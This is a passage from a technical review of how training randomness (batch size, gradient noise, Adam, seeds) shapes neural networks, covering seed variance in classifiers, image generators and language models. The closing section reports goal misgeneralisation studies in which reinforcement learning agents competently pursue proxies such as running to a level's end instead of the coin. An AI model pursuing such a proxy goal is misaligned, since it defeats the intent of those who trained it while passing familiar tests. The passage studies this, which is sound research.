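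This is good evidence that, on these tasks, batch size does not lead training to a different kind of function. It does not show that every run learns the same function, because the standard of similarity was the distance between two runs with different seeds. The measurement also averages over test data of the same kind as the training data. If two models disagreed completely on one input in a thousand and agreed on the rest, their average distance would be 0.001. A model that relies on the cow and one that relies on the grass would have a distance of zero unless some test photographs showed one without the other.

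### The noise scale and the critical batch size

How noisy a minibatch is depends on the size of the gradient as well as the size of the errors. McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, compared the two with the gradient noise scale,

B_simple = Tr Σ / ‖∇L‖²,

where Σ is the covariance of the gradients of single examples. In the earlier four-example model at θ = 5, the gradients have a mean of 2 and a variance of 10, so the noise scale is 10/2² = 2.5.

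If the curvature is the same in every direction, the best possible step with batch size B reduces the loss on average by

(largest possible reduction)/(1 + B_simple/B).

The largest possible reduction in the example is 2, from a single full-gradient step that reaches θ = 3.

| Batch size (with repeats) | Best learning rate | Average reduction per step | Reduction per example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.29 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
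| 5 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 0.27 |
| 25 | 0.91 | 1.82 | 0.07 |
| 250 | 0.99 | 1.98 | 0.008 |

Increasing the batch from 25 to 250 examples uses ten times as much data for hardly any extra progress. Larger batches become worthwhile closer to the minimum. At θ = 3.1, for example, the gradient is only 0.1, so the noise scale is 1,000.

McCandlish and colleagues defined the critical batch size for a whole run as the one at which training needs twice the minimum number of steps and twice the minimum number of examples to reach a given loss. They predicted it would be close to the noise scale, averaged over training. Across eight tasks, from recognising digits to playing the video game Dota 2, the noise scale predicted the largest useful batch size to within about an order of magnitude.

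Measurements in language models have not supported the noise scale as a substitute for the critical batch size. In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) trained saved copies of the OLMo language models (1 and 7 billion parameters) for another 2 billion tokens at each of several batch sizes. For both models, the largest batch size that raised the loss by no more than 0.01 was close to zero at the start of training, rose quickly, and levelled off at about 4,096 documents, or 17 million tokens. The noise scale was several orders of magnitude smaller. Its derivation assumes SGD and equal curvature in every direction, and neither assumption holds for these models.

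The critical batch size seems to depend more on the amount of training data than on the size of the model. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) uses a formula that Hanlin Zhang and colleagues fitted in 2024, in which the critical batch size for a run on D tokens is about 22.9 × D^0.47 tokens. This gives a batch of about 390,000 tokens for a run on a billion tokens and 4.1 million for a run on 152 billion.

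Merrill and colleagues then trained the smaller OLMo model on 608 billion tokens with three batch size schedules, and then on another 50 billion tokens while the learning rate fell to zero. The last column below measures how well each model predicts the correct answers to standard test questions (lower is better).

| Batch size (documents) | Steps saved | Final training loss | Loss on test answers |
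|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0% | 2.549 | 1.000 |
| 1,024, rising to 4,096 | 43% | 2.543 | 1.008 |
| 4,096 | 75% | 2.551 | 1.019 |

The rising schedule had the lowest training loss, but the small-batch model did best on the test answers. The differences are small, and Merrill and colleagues do not report how much results vary between seeds, so this is only weak evidence that batch size affects more than the training loss.

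In *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models*, Marek, Lotfi and colleagues (2025) trained with the smallest possible batch, one sequence. Many developers had thought this unstable. They traced much of the trouble to Adam's parameter β₂, which sets how quickly the weight of past squared gradients decays. With β₂ = 0.95, that weight halves in about 13.5 steps, which is about 6,900 sequences at a batch size of 512 but fewer than 14 at a batch size of one. Keeping the same half-life in tokens at a batch size of one requires a β₂ of about 0.9999.

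With this correction, a 1.3-billion-parameter model reached a lower loss with a batch size of one than with a standard configuration using batches of 512. That baseline was too expensive to tune, however, and in a 124-million-parameter model where the baseline was tuned, the two batch sizes performed equally well. Training with small batches was also less sensitive to badly chosen settings.

Marek and colleagues compared runs on equal amounts of data instead of equal numbers of steps, so these results need not contradict those of Vyas and colleagues. They attribute the advantage of small batches to shorter steps, which depend less on accurate predictions about distant parts of the loss surface. They do not claim that noise selects a better solution.

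### Lowering the learning rate

Lowering the learning rate also reduces jitter. In the four-example model with one example per batch, a learning rate of 0.1 leaves an average excess loss of about 0.26 at the end of training. Continuing training at a rate of 0.01 reduces this to about 0.025. Using ten times as many examples per batch has nearly the same effect, which is why the loss fell so sharply when Vyas and colleagues increased the batch size.

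Less jitter makes the loss easier to forecast. In *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) trained transformers with about 10 to 80 million parameters to predict chess moves and the contents of small images. They gave each model roughly the amount of data that makes the best use of computing power for its size. From every loss they subtracted an estimate L₀ of the lowest loss that any amount of training could reach. They then divided each run's curve by its own final value:

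ℓ(x) = (loss after a fraction x of training − L₀)/(final loss − L₀).

The resulting curves were nearly identical for all model sizes. Qiu and colleagues explain this by a common pattern in which the loss is L₀ plus a term that shrinks as the amount of data grows and a term that shrinks as the model grows. When computing power is used as efficiently as possible, these two terms end training in the same ratio at every model size, so a larger model has a lower curve of the same shape. For example, if the terms are equal at the end and the data term falls as one over the square root of the data, then ℓ is 1.5 a quarter of the way through training for any model size.

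With a constant learning rate, the loss curves for different model sizes, each divided by its final loss, differed by about as much as a single model's loss varied between seeds. When the learning rate fell to zero, they differed by less than this for up to the last half of training. Dividing by the final loss helps because a run whose loss is slightly high by chance late in training usually also ends with a slightly high loss, so much of the deviation cancels.

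Researchers can use the shared curve to forecast a run's final loss. If ℓ is 1.25 after 80% of training and a new run's loss is 0.50 above L₀ at that point, its final loss should be about 0.40 above L₀. The forecast requires an accurate L₀ and the same learning rate schedule. Qiu and colleagues also found that the curves separated when they scaled the learning rate or the amount of data badly.

### How Adam changes the effect of noise

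For each parameter, Adam keeps a running average m of past gradients and a running average v of their squares, and moves the parameter by −ηm/√v. Two settings, β₁ and β₂, determine how slowly m and v change. Dividing by √v shrinks the steps for parameters whose gradients are usually large, which alters the drift along a manifold of minima.

With SGD and label noise, the variance of the fluctuations across a valley does not depend on the valley's curvature a, so the slope along the valley floor is proportional to a′. With Adam, √v is proportional to √a, so the variance is proportional to 1/√a and the slope is proportional to a′/√a, the derivative of 2√a.

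*Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness* (Li, Wen and Lyu, 2025) proves that, under label noise, SGD reduces the sum of the curvatures along the individual parameters, whereas Adam reduces the sum of their square roots. The two optimizers can therefore favour different minima. If the curvatures are 4 and 4 at one minimum and 9 and 0 at another, SGD favours the first, where the sum of the curvatures is smaller (8 against 9), and Adam favours the second, where the sum of their square roots is smaller (3 against 4).

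In some networks, Adam's measure favours solutions with few nonzero weights. In the cow-and-grass model with two equal weights per feature, (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2) have the same sum of curvatures, but the sum of the square roots of the curvatures is 1.4 times as large at (1, 1) as at the other two. Adam should therefore drift from using both features equally towards using only one. It would keep the feature with the larger weight, so a small early difference between the weights could determine the output for a cow on a beach.

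Li and colleagues confirmed that Adam tends to find sparse solutions in diagonal linear networks, where it recovered the correct weights from less data than SGD. Adam had no such advantage in matrix factorisation, where a good solution has low rank instead of few nonzero weights. The theorem assumes a small learning rate, a β₂ very close to 1, and parameters already near a manifold of minima. Marek and colleagues suspect that language models stop training far from convergence, so the last assumption may not hold for them.

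Cattaneo and Shigida (2026), in *The Effect of Mini-Batch Noise on the Implicit Bias of Adam*, study an earlier stage, when the full gradient is not yet zero. They measure sharpness by the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's components, which indicates how much the loss could rise if every parameter moved slightly. Because Adam uses old gradients, its path differs a little from that of a method without memory. Without minibatch noise, this difference favours sharper regions when β₂ is larger than β₁, with a strength of

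β₂/(1 − β₂) − β₁/(1 − β₁).

For β₁ = 0.9, this is 0 when β₂ is also 0.9, 10 when it is 0.95, and 990 when it is 0.999. Minibatch noise adds an opposing effect proportional to the noise scale divided by the batch size. Raising β₂ therefore favours flatter regions if the batch is much smaller than twice the noise scale, and sharper regions if the batch is much larger.

The effect reversed direction as predicted in a small transformer trained for many passes over its data and in a 280-million-parameter language model trained for one pass over about 25 billion tokens. Cattaneo and Shigida used one average noise level for all parameters instead of a separate level for each, and they claim to predict only the direction of the effect. If the very low noise scales that Merrill and colleagues measured are typical, large language models train with batches far larger than the size at which the effect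 reverses, so Adam's memory affects sharpness more than minibatch noise does.

Li and colleagues found that β₁ has no effect on which minimum Adam tends to reach, while Cattaneo and Shigida found that it affects sharpness. The results are compatible, because near a manifold of minima the running average of the gradients and the current gradient have almost the same average effect. Cattaneo and Shigida also cite evidence that sharpness after a single pass affects how well a language model withstands further training or rounding of its weights. Batch size could therefore influence later training even if, as Vyas and colleagues found, it hardly affects predictions on familiar data.

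### When a model's actions determine its data

In reinforcement learning, a model takes actions, often partly at random, and learns from the rewards that follow, so its early actions affect what data it learns from later. In ordinary language model pretraining, the model's current weights do not influence which text it sees next. McCandlish and colleagues also expect noisier gradients in complex reinforcement learning tasks, because the environment is random and it is hard to tell which of many actions earned a reward. OpenAI's Dota 2 agent trained on batches of over a million time steps.

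Suppose a robot can leave a building by a north or a south exit, and either earns a reward of 1. It goes north with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where z is its only parameter and starts at 0. The simplest policy-gradient method makes each rewarded action more likely, here by adding η(1 − p) to z after a trip north and subtracting ηp after a trip south, where η is the learning rate. These changes cancel on average, so training on the exact gradient would leave p at ½. But with η = 1 and one trip per update, p is 0.62 after one trip north and 0.71 after two, or 0.38 and 0.29 after one and two trips south. As training continues, the robot becomes increasingly likely to be using one exit almost exclusively, and which one differs between runs.

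Subtracting the average reward from each reward, a standard correction, prevents this in the example because every trip earns exactly the average. The correction is not enough if the robot often fails to get out at first and improves only at the exit it uses. A few extra trips north then make north the more rewarding exit, and from then on even the exact gradient pushes the robot towards north.

Larger batches reduce the initial imbalance. With 10,000 trips per update, the share of trips north in the first batch typically differs from 50% by only 0.5 percentage points. But a smaller imbalance may only delay the split, as at a saddle point. Reducing the noise midway, as Vyas and colleagues did, would not bring the robot back to a shared path, because once it almost never goes south, it collects too little experience there to improve.

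## How far repeated runs differ in practice

Two runs of the same training recipe can have nearly equal test scores but answer many questions differently. They can differ far more on inputs unlike the training data. Most of the studies below changed both the initial weights and the data order, so they do not isolate gradient noise.

### Average scores and the luck of the test set

Test accuracy usually varies little between seeds. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (Le and Cao, 2026) cites a 2021 experiment by Picard with 50 seeds of an ImageNet classifier. The standard deviation of accuracy was 0.1 percentage points, and the best and worst networks were 0.5 points apart. Fifty draws from a normal distribution with that standard deviation would typically span about 0.45 points, so the best network was no better than expected by chance.

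Even this small spread exaggerates the real differences in accuracy. Suppose that a share q of all runs classify a certain image correctly. The result of a single run on that image has variance q(1 − q), and with only two classes, two runs disagree about the image with probability 2q(1 − q). If all the networks would be equally accurate on an endless supply of images, the variance of their accuracy on n test images is on average

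D/(2n),

where D is the share of images on which two runs disagree. Summers and Dinneen's classifiers disagreed on about 10.7% of 10,000 images, which gives a standard deviation of 0.23 points. They measured 0.26 when every source of randomness varied. The luck of which images were in the test set could therefore account for about four-fifths of the variance. (With ten classes instead of two, the formula slightly overstates the effect of luck.)

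Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, proves a related result for networks that are calibrated as a group. In such a group, for example, about 70% of the images that 70% of runs label as cats are cats. With two classes, D equals the error rate under this condition, so networks that make any errors must show some spread on a finite test set. Trained networks approximately meet the condition, and Jordan finds that their accuracy on the whole distribution of images hardly varies. Le and Cao cite a direct check from the same work, in which the accuracy of different seeds on one set of test data had a correlation of only 3.1% with their accuracy on another, so choosing the seed with the best validation score would have gained almost nothing.

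The training recipe still affects how much runs differ. In one of Jordan's comparisons, removing data augmentation lowered average accuracy about as much as removing 80% of the training data, but the runs without augmentation varied far more.

### Image generators and reruns with the same seed

Image generators trained with different seeds differ in overall quality. Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026), in *The FID Lottery*, trained a generator on ImageNet with 25 seeds and scored ten sets of images from each network. They used the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of 50,000 generated images with those of real ones; lower is better. The networks' average scores ranged from 33.75 to 35.42. The standard deviation between networks was 0.438, about three times the 0.137 between sets of images from the same network. Generating more images from one network reduces only the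 uncertainty that comes from sampling images.

Dufour and colleagues also varied one source of randomness at a time. Their training method adds fresh noise to the images at every step, and both this noise and the choice of minibatches contribute to gradient noise.

| What varied between runs | Standard deviation of FID |
|---|---|
| Everything | 0.438 |
| Noise added to the images | 0.336 |
| Initial weights | 0.294 |
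| Data order | 0.221 |
| Only rounding on graphics processors | 0.047 |

With 20 to 25 runs, an estimated standard deviation is typically off by about 15%, so the results for added noise and initial weights are too close to rank. But networks that started from identical weights still showed most of the full spread, which is good evidence that gradient noise matters here. When only the data order varied, most runs scored almost the same, but a few did noticeably worse.

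The last row comes from 24 reruns with the same seed. Rounding alone made their weights differ by about 5–6% of their size, but FID hardly changed. Summers and Dinneen, by contrast, found that rounding alone produced nearly the full spread in accuracy. One possible explanation is that rounding changes which images a classifier gets right without changing its long-run accuracy. Rounding errors may also become large only after training has passed the early stage that Kwok and colleagues found most sensitive.

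Hsu, Ko and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison on a smaller scale in *LODESTAR*. They used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write a short text that helps a second model answer questions from retrieved passages. Three runs that differed only in the grouping and order of the training questions scored 0.5343, 0.5283 and 0.5390 on a measure of overlap with the correct answers, a standard deviation of 0.0054. A repeat of the first run with the same seed scored 0.5333, a change of 0.0010. The two runs still differed because the model sampled different text during training, and one repeat is too few to show how much such reruns usually vary.

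### Individual answers from language models

*PolyPythias* allows the same comparison of averages and individual answers for language models trained from scratch. Including the original Pythia models, it provides ten runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Each run has its own initial weights and data order.

Runs of the same size had similar average accuracy on standard tests, apart from two runs of the largest model, but they often chose different answers to the same question. *PolyPythias* measures agreement on multiple-choice questions with Cohen's κ, which is 0 for agreement at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. Agreement peaked at about 0.7 near step 1,000, perhaps because all the models were still giving the same wrong default answer. It fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there until training ended at step 143,000. If two models would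 agree on 25% of questions by chance, a κ of 0.5 means they agree on 62.5%.

The two exceptional runs had sudden spikes in their loss. Their weight statistics diverged from those of the other runs long before their test scores fell, which suggests that monitoring the weights could give an early warning. But reliably forecasting final performance required data from at least 120,000 of the 143,000 steps, which is too late to save much computing time.

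Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, followed five of the ten runs at each size. They compared the probabilities that the models gave to every possible next token, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two models give identical probabilities. They found four phases:

| Steps | What happened |
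|---|---|
| 0–16 | All models gave nearly equal probability to every token |
| 16–256 | Models became more alike as they learned how common each token is |
| 256–2,000 | Models diverged sharply as they began to use context |
| After 2,000 | Larger models slowly became more alike again |

The loss fell throughout, including while the models diverged. This is possible because two models can give the correct word the same probability but divide the rest differently among the wrong words. Suppose there are four possible next words and two models give each a probability of 0.25. Both have a loss of 2 bits, and the divergence between them is zero. Later, both give the correct word a probability of 0.5, but the first model gives 0.4 to one wrong word and 0.05 to each of the other two, while the second gives its 0.4 to a different wrong word. Each model's loss has fallen to 1 bit, but the divergence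 between them has risen to 1.05 bits.

By the end of training, the models agreed closely on frequent tokens and on function words such as "the" and "of", but less on nouns, verbs and adjectives. On rare tokens, they agreed less than they had before training started.

*Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (Kishino, Takase and colleagues, 2025) compares the average difference between runs with the effects of other common changes. Seven of the 410-million-parameter runs, excluding the two unstable ones, differed by about 0.1 bits per byte of text. Models of different sizes differed by 0.15 to 1.7 bits, and rounding the weights of popular models to eight bits changed their predictions by a median of 0.44 bits. Changing the seed therefore has a small effect on average predictions compared with other common changes, even though it alters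 many answers to individual questions.

### Unfamiliar inputs

Researchers first documented large differences between runs on unfamiliar inputs in models that are now old. In 2020, Tom McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence implies another. The models scored nearly the same on ordinary test examples but differed widely on examples that depended on syntax. Alexander D'Amour and colleagues used the term underspecification for the general problem, in which a training recipe can produce many networks that do equally well on the usual test but behave differently elsewhere, as in the cow-and-grass example.

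Changing the data order may be enough to cause such a split. In *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*, Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned pretrained image networks to judge whether two objects in a picture were identical, training each network on one kind of object and testing it on three others. Four of the five vision transformers trained on abstract squiggles were almost always right on handwritten characters, coloured shapes and photographs of objects, while the fifth did much worse on all three. Two of the five convolutional networks trained on handwritten characters had similarly low scores.

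Tartaglini and colleagues report that only the composition of the minibatches varied between these runs, so they conclude that the order of examples can determine whether a network finds the general solution. Rounding could also have helped to separate the runs. One low result in five gives only a rough idea of how common the low group is, since the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 0.5% to 72%. The other recipes they tested did not split in this way on all three sets, but if one run in five belonged to a low group, about a third of five-run samples would contain no low runs.

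Le and Cao found a wide spread on a stricter measure, certified robustness. An image counts as certified if software can prove that no change to its pixels below a certain size would alter the network's answer. They trained ten networks on handwritten digits with different seeds. Average accuracy was 99.47%, with a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points. At one size of change, the software certified an average of 54.3% of the same 100 images, with a standard deviation of 28.9 percentage points.

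The contrast arises partly because Le and Cao stopped training each network when its test accuracy reached 99.4%. The software had only five minutes per image, so it may have failed to find a proof even where no damaging change exists. Still, if certification succeeded or failed independently on each image, chance variation over 100 images would produce a standard deviation of at most about 5 percentage points, so the networks must differ in how easily the software can certify them. Results on two halves of the images were also strongly correlated, unlike the accuracies that Jordan compared.

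Le and Cao repeated the experiment with photographs of frost on Mars. The standard deviation was mostly between 4.9 and 6.3 points, close to what chance could produce, but it reached 11.8 at the largest change they tested. The extreme result for handwritten digits may therefore not be typical.

### Averages that hide two groups

When runs fall into separate groups, their average may not describe any of them. For example, successful runs might score 90% on a task and failed runs 10%, with success becoming more likely as models grow.

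| Model size | Runs that succeed | Average score | Most common score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 10% | 18% | 10% |
| Medium | 40% | 42% | 10% |
| Large | 60% | 58% | 90% |
| Very large | 90% | 82% | 90% |

No medium or large model scores close to its group's average. From medium to large, the chance of success rises by only 20 percentage points, while the most common score rises by 80. A researcher who trains one model of each size would probably see a sudden jump in score, but the seeds would influence the size at which it appears.

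In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers from hundreds of random seeds to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many model sizes, the runs split into a group that succeeded and a group that failed. As model size increased, the most common score jumped, while the average score and the share of runs scoring above 20% mostly rose gradually.

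The share of successful runs jumped between two layers and three, and success first became common at three. Single-layer models of any width were perfect on the lengths they had trained on but never succeeded on longer numbers. A model therefore needs some minimum capacity before the seed can make a difference.

All-or-nothing scoring can make runs falsely appear to form two groups, because one wrong digit makes a whole answer wrong. To check for this, Zhao and colleagues measured the loss on the worst-predicted symbol in each answer, which changes smoothly as predictions improve, and found that the runs still formed two groups.

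Training a large language model hundreds of times would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues approximated repeated training with pretrained Qwen2.5 models. They reset the weights of the last attention layer and the output layer to random values, then continued training the whole model on a mixture of news text and multiple-choice exam questions, 80 times for each mixture. With 5% exam questions, most of the half-billion-parameter models scored close to zero. With 10%, one group stayed near zero and another scored 25% (the level of guessing) or higher. With more than 20%, all 80 scored about 25% or higher.

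The models that scored near zero did not give answers in the required format, so the split reflects whether a model learned to answer multiple-choice questions more than how much it knew. It also reflects the random weights in the new layers, so it is weak evidence about gradient noise.

Similar splits seem to occur in ordinary pretraining. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) examines ten runs at each of the five model sizes used in *PolyPythias*. Models gained some abilities abruptly and at random, when they learned the attention patterns that a task required. This is compatible with the consistent averages in *PolyPythias*, since an average over several tasks can hide a sudden gain on one of them.

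### Outcomes too rare to see

Zhao and colleagues could see two groups because both were common. Suppose instead that one training run in 500 produces a seriously different network. The chance that five runs all miss this outcome is

(499/500)⁵ ≈ 0.99.

If an outcome occurs in about 0.2% of runs, it would take about 1,500 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Five runs with ordinary results rule out, at the 95% level, only outcomes that occur in more than about 45% of runs, and eighty such runs lower that threshold to about 3.7%.

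Testing a single network more thoroughly doesn't solve this problem, because every test concerns the same run. It does help find failures that are rare across inputs rather than across runs. If every run produces a network that fails on one input in 500, testing any one of these networks on 3,000 random inputs will almost certainly reveal a failure.

Fitting a normal distribution to a few runs can also miss a low-scoring group. If the sample were five of Tartaglini and colleagues' successful networks, the fitted curve would have a high average and a small spread, and scores as low as the other group's would seem practically impossible.

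### Whether larger models differ less

Fehlauer and colleagues provide the best evidence that larger language models are more repeatable. After step 2,000, runs of their larger models grew similar more quickly, while runs of the smallest ended training about as different from one another as they had begun. Their five runs at the largest size included one of the two that *PolyPythias* identifies as unstable. Including that run would tend to make the largest models look less alike, so it cannot explain the trend.

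Zhao and colleagues also found that larger models learned a given task more reliably. When exam questions made up 10% of the training mixture, the Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 billion parameters all scored about as well as guessing or better, whereas the smaller ones split into two groups. However, the larger models made five passes through the data and the smaller ones two, so the extra training may explain part of the difference. The larger models also split into two groups when the mixture contained fewer exam questions. If this pattern is general, scale makes an existing ability more reliable, but models of every size still learn some harder tasks in only some runs.

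Among the four image generators that Dufour and colleagues trained, larger models were not more repeatable. After two million steps, the standard deviation of FID across seeds was 0.74% of the average for the smallest model and 1.42% for the largest. With the largest model, the best seed matched the worst seed's two-million-step score after only one million steps. Early results also poorly predicted which seeds would do best. The correlation between the seeds' ranking after 200,000 steps and their final ranking was between 0.39 and 0.61, depending on the model.

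For small language models, average loss and average scores on familiar tests already vary fairly little between runs, so scale has the most room to reduce variation in individual answers and in responses to unfamiliar inputs. The evidence on both is limited to small models. The repeated pretraining runs described here stop at 410 million parameters, and the only two unstable runs were at that size. Another group has trained a 7-billion-parameter model from ten seeds, but *PolyPythias* notes that the intermediate checkpoints are not public.

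## Whether training randomness decides what a system pursues

Differences between runs on unfamiliar inputs have further consequences when the trained system acts, because an agent can skilfully pursue the wrong outcome. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) uses the term goal misgeneralisation for an agent that stays competent in a new situation but pursues something other than what its reward was for. The robot described earlier, which walks to the green lamp instead of the exit, is an example. This can happen only if the intended goal and some substitute, called a proxy, earn about the same reward during training. If several proxies do, random details of a run might determine which one the agent learns.

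### A coin at the end of the level

In CoinRun, a simple video game, the agent starts at the left of each level and earns a reward of 10 for getting past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 generated levels in which the coin was always at the right-hand end, then tested them with the coin in random places. The agents still ran skilfully to the end of the level and usually ignored the coin. The reward had always depended on the coin, but during training, running to the right-hand end earned just as much reward as seeking the coin.

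An agent that ignores the coin may still bump into it, so Langosco and colleagues used an invisible coin to measure how often this happens. Agents trained only with the coin at the end of the level missed a visible coin less often than an invisible one, so the coin did have some influence on them. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the misgeneralisation, and larger shares reduced it further.

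The coin always lay next to a wall in the training levels, so "run right" and "go to the wall" both fitted as proxies for reaching it. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent passed through it in all 114 episodes in which it got that far. But the critic, the part of the network that estimates future reward, gave its highest estimates just to the left of the wall. Two parts of the network had therefore learned different proxies from the same experience.

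Langosco and colleagues report that the behaviour in each of their experiments was consistent across several seeds. The proxy learned in CoinRun therefore seems to have depended on the levels and the learning method, and hardly at all on the random details of the run.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) examined how many informative levels an agent needs. In one task, a mouse looks for cheese that is nearly always in the top left corner of a maze. If each level's return is between 0 and 1, and the cheese is elsewhere in 1% of levels, always going to the corner lowers the mouse's average return by at most 0.01. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible average can therefore produce a mouse that pursues either the cheese or the corner.

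The experiments varied the share of informative levels from 0.001% to 10%. With standard training, mice kept going to the corner until the share reached about 10%. In a second task, where the cheese usually lay on a dish and the proxy was to find the dish, about 1% was enough. So the 2% that worked in CoinRun is not a general threshold.

Gradient noise might matter more when informative levels are rare. If each update uses 256 levels and one level in 10,000 is informative, about 97% of updates contain no evidence against the proxy, and chance determines when the other 3% occur. Abdel Sadek and colleagues did not test this, but they showed that choosing the levels differently changes the result. Their alternative methods train more often on levels with high regret, where the agent earns much less than it could have. A mouse that ignores the cheese has high regret exactly on the levels where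 the cheese is out of the corner. In the corner task, every method of this kind produced mice that sought the cheese when only 1% of levels were informative. The approach can fail when regret is hard to estimate, as it did for one method in a more complex game with keys and chests.

### A thousand maze agents

Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89% of the time, which suggests it had learned the line's colour and not its shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained over 1,000 agents to investigate the cause in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023).

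Ramanauskas and Şimşek first found a problem with the original test. The agent received a shrunken image of the maze, in which a line disappeared about half the time and a gem about a fifth of the time, so in many episodes the agent could not have seen the red line. They built a simpler version with a 5 × 5 maze, pure colours, objects that were always visible and no dead ends. Training an agent in it took about 40 minutes on a graphics processor instead of 40 hours.

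Most experiments used 100 agents trained with different seeds, each tested on the same 1,000 new levels. A trained agent took about 4 steps to reach an object, compared with 96 for random movement, so episode length showed whether an agent was still competent. An agent on its way to one object stepped on an invisible second object about 20% of the time, so an agent that reached one object first 80% of the time was counted as fully preferring it.

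Given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, most of the 100 agents strongly preferred the gem, as in the original study. When the line was green instead, many agents preferred the line, while others still preferred the gem. The agents differed only in their random seed, and most remained competent.

The explanation that Ramanauskas and Şimşek propose depends on how a computer stores colour. An image has separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow is bright in both red and green. Against a black background, the objects look like this in each channel:

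| Object | Red channel | Green channel |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (training goal) | Line | Line |
| Yellow gem | Gem | Gem |
| Red line | Line | Nothing |
| Green line | Nothing | Line |

In training, an agent can find the yellow line through either the red or the green channel. An agent that relies on green cannot detect a red line, so it goes to the gem. It prefers a green line to the gem, because a green line looks the same to it as the yellow line it trained on. An agent that relies on red does the reverse. An apparent preference for colour or shape may therefore come from an arbitrary choice of channel.

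Training on black backgrounds supports this explanation. When 100 new agents had to choose between a red line and a green line, about as many preferred red as green, and many had no strong preference. An agent's choice in this test accounted for 56% of the variation in how often it preferred a yellow gem to a red line. The stronger tendency towards the gem in the first experiment may have come from the background textures, whose colours are unevenly spread across the channels.

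But the choice of channel cannot be the whole explanation. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained another 100 agents to find a red line on a black background. The line is visible in only one channel, so they expected no split. When given a yellow line and a red gem, about half of these agents pursued the line and the rest pursued the gem. The researchers could not explain this result.

The study also shows that agreement on one test is weak evidence of a shared effective goal. Most of the first 100 agents appeared to pursue the same goal when tested with the red line, but testing with the green line showed that they did not.

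To look for rarer behaviour, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to find a white line, which is visible in all three colour channels, and tested each on 11 pairs of objects. Only one agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly competent. Another did worse than random movement when both lines were pure red, green or blue. Each test used 1,000 levels, so measurement error does not explain these differences. Their frequency is much less certain. One case in 512 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.005% to 1.1%, and the researchers picked out the unusual agents after searching 22 measurements of each one.

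The seed in these experiments set both the initial weights and the training levels. The random choice of levels contributes to gradient noise, but the experiments do not separate its effect from that of the initial weights. A direct test would train 100 agents with the same initial weights on different levels, and another 100 with different initial weights on the same levels. At 40 minutes each, the 200 agents would take about 133 hours of computing, roughly as much as three agents in the original maze.

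### Forecasting preferences from training history

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found that an agent's training history is a fairly good guide to its preferences, which suggests that chance does not determine most of what it pursues. They trained 298 maze agents to reach objects such as a red cross or a blue diamond. Some agents had one goal throughout and others had a second goal in a later stage, and some mazes contained a distracting object that gave no reward. They then tested each agent on all 276 pairs of 24 objects, with 100 episodes per pair.

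Brown and Young first asked whether the preferences were coherent. If an agent usually chooses a cross over a ring and a ring over a diamond, it should choose a cross over a diamond even more often. They used three-quarters of each agent's comparisons to score the objects for that agent, then predicted the rest from the differences between scores. Excluding near-ties, the scores identified the preferred object in 89.7% of the remaining comparisons. This measures how consistent each agent is, and does not show that anyone could have forecast its preferences before training.

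Brown and Young developed a method called latent policy gradients. It replaces the agent's 4.8 million parameters with ten hidden variables, which determine how much the agent values each colour and shape, and simulates training on these variables alone. Each stage raises the value of the goal object to a fixed target, with more of the increase going to features that are easier for the network to detect.

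Suppose the target is 1, and shapes are twice as noticeable as colours. In this method the gain is proportional to the square of noticeability, so an agent trained on a red cross comes to value "cross" at 0.8 and "red" at 0.2. If its second goal is a red ring, that object already has value 0.2 because it is red. Training adds the missing 0.8 in the same proportions, bringing "ring" to 0.64 and "red" to 0.36. The agent still values "cross" at 0.8, so it prefers crosses to rings, even though rings were its more recent goal. Reversing the two stages would reverse the preference.

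In Brown and Young's agents, values from the first stage persisted after the second, and a feature shared by both goals grew stronger and hindered the agents from learning a new one. Reversing the order of the stages changed the final preferences markedly when the goals shared a feature, but not when they shared none.

The table compares forecasts by their average Kullback–Leibler divergence from the agents' actual choices, so lower is better.

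| Forecast based on | Divergence |
|---|---|
| Nothing (every outcome equally likely) | 0.368 |
| Last training stage only | 0.204 |
| All stages, ignoring their order | 0.153 |
| All stages in order | 0.151 |
| Scores fitted to each agent's own choices | 0.092 |

The full method identified the preferred object in 79% to 88% of clear comparisons, depending on how the researchers treated episodes in which the agent reached neither object. It did almost as well on training histories not used to fit it. Earlier stages clearly matter, but across all the agents their order added little.

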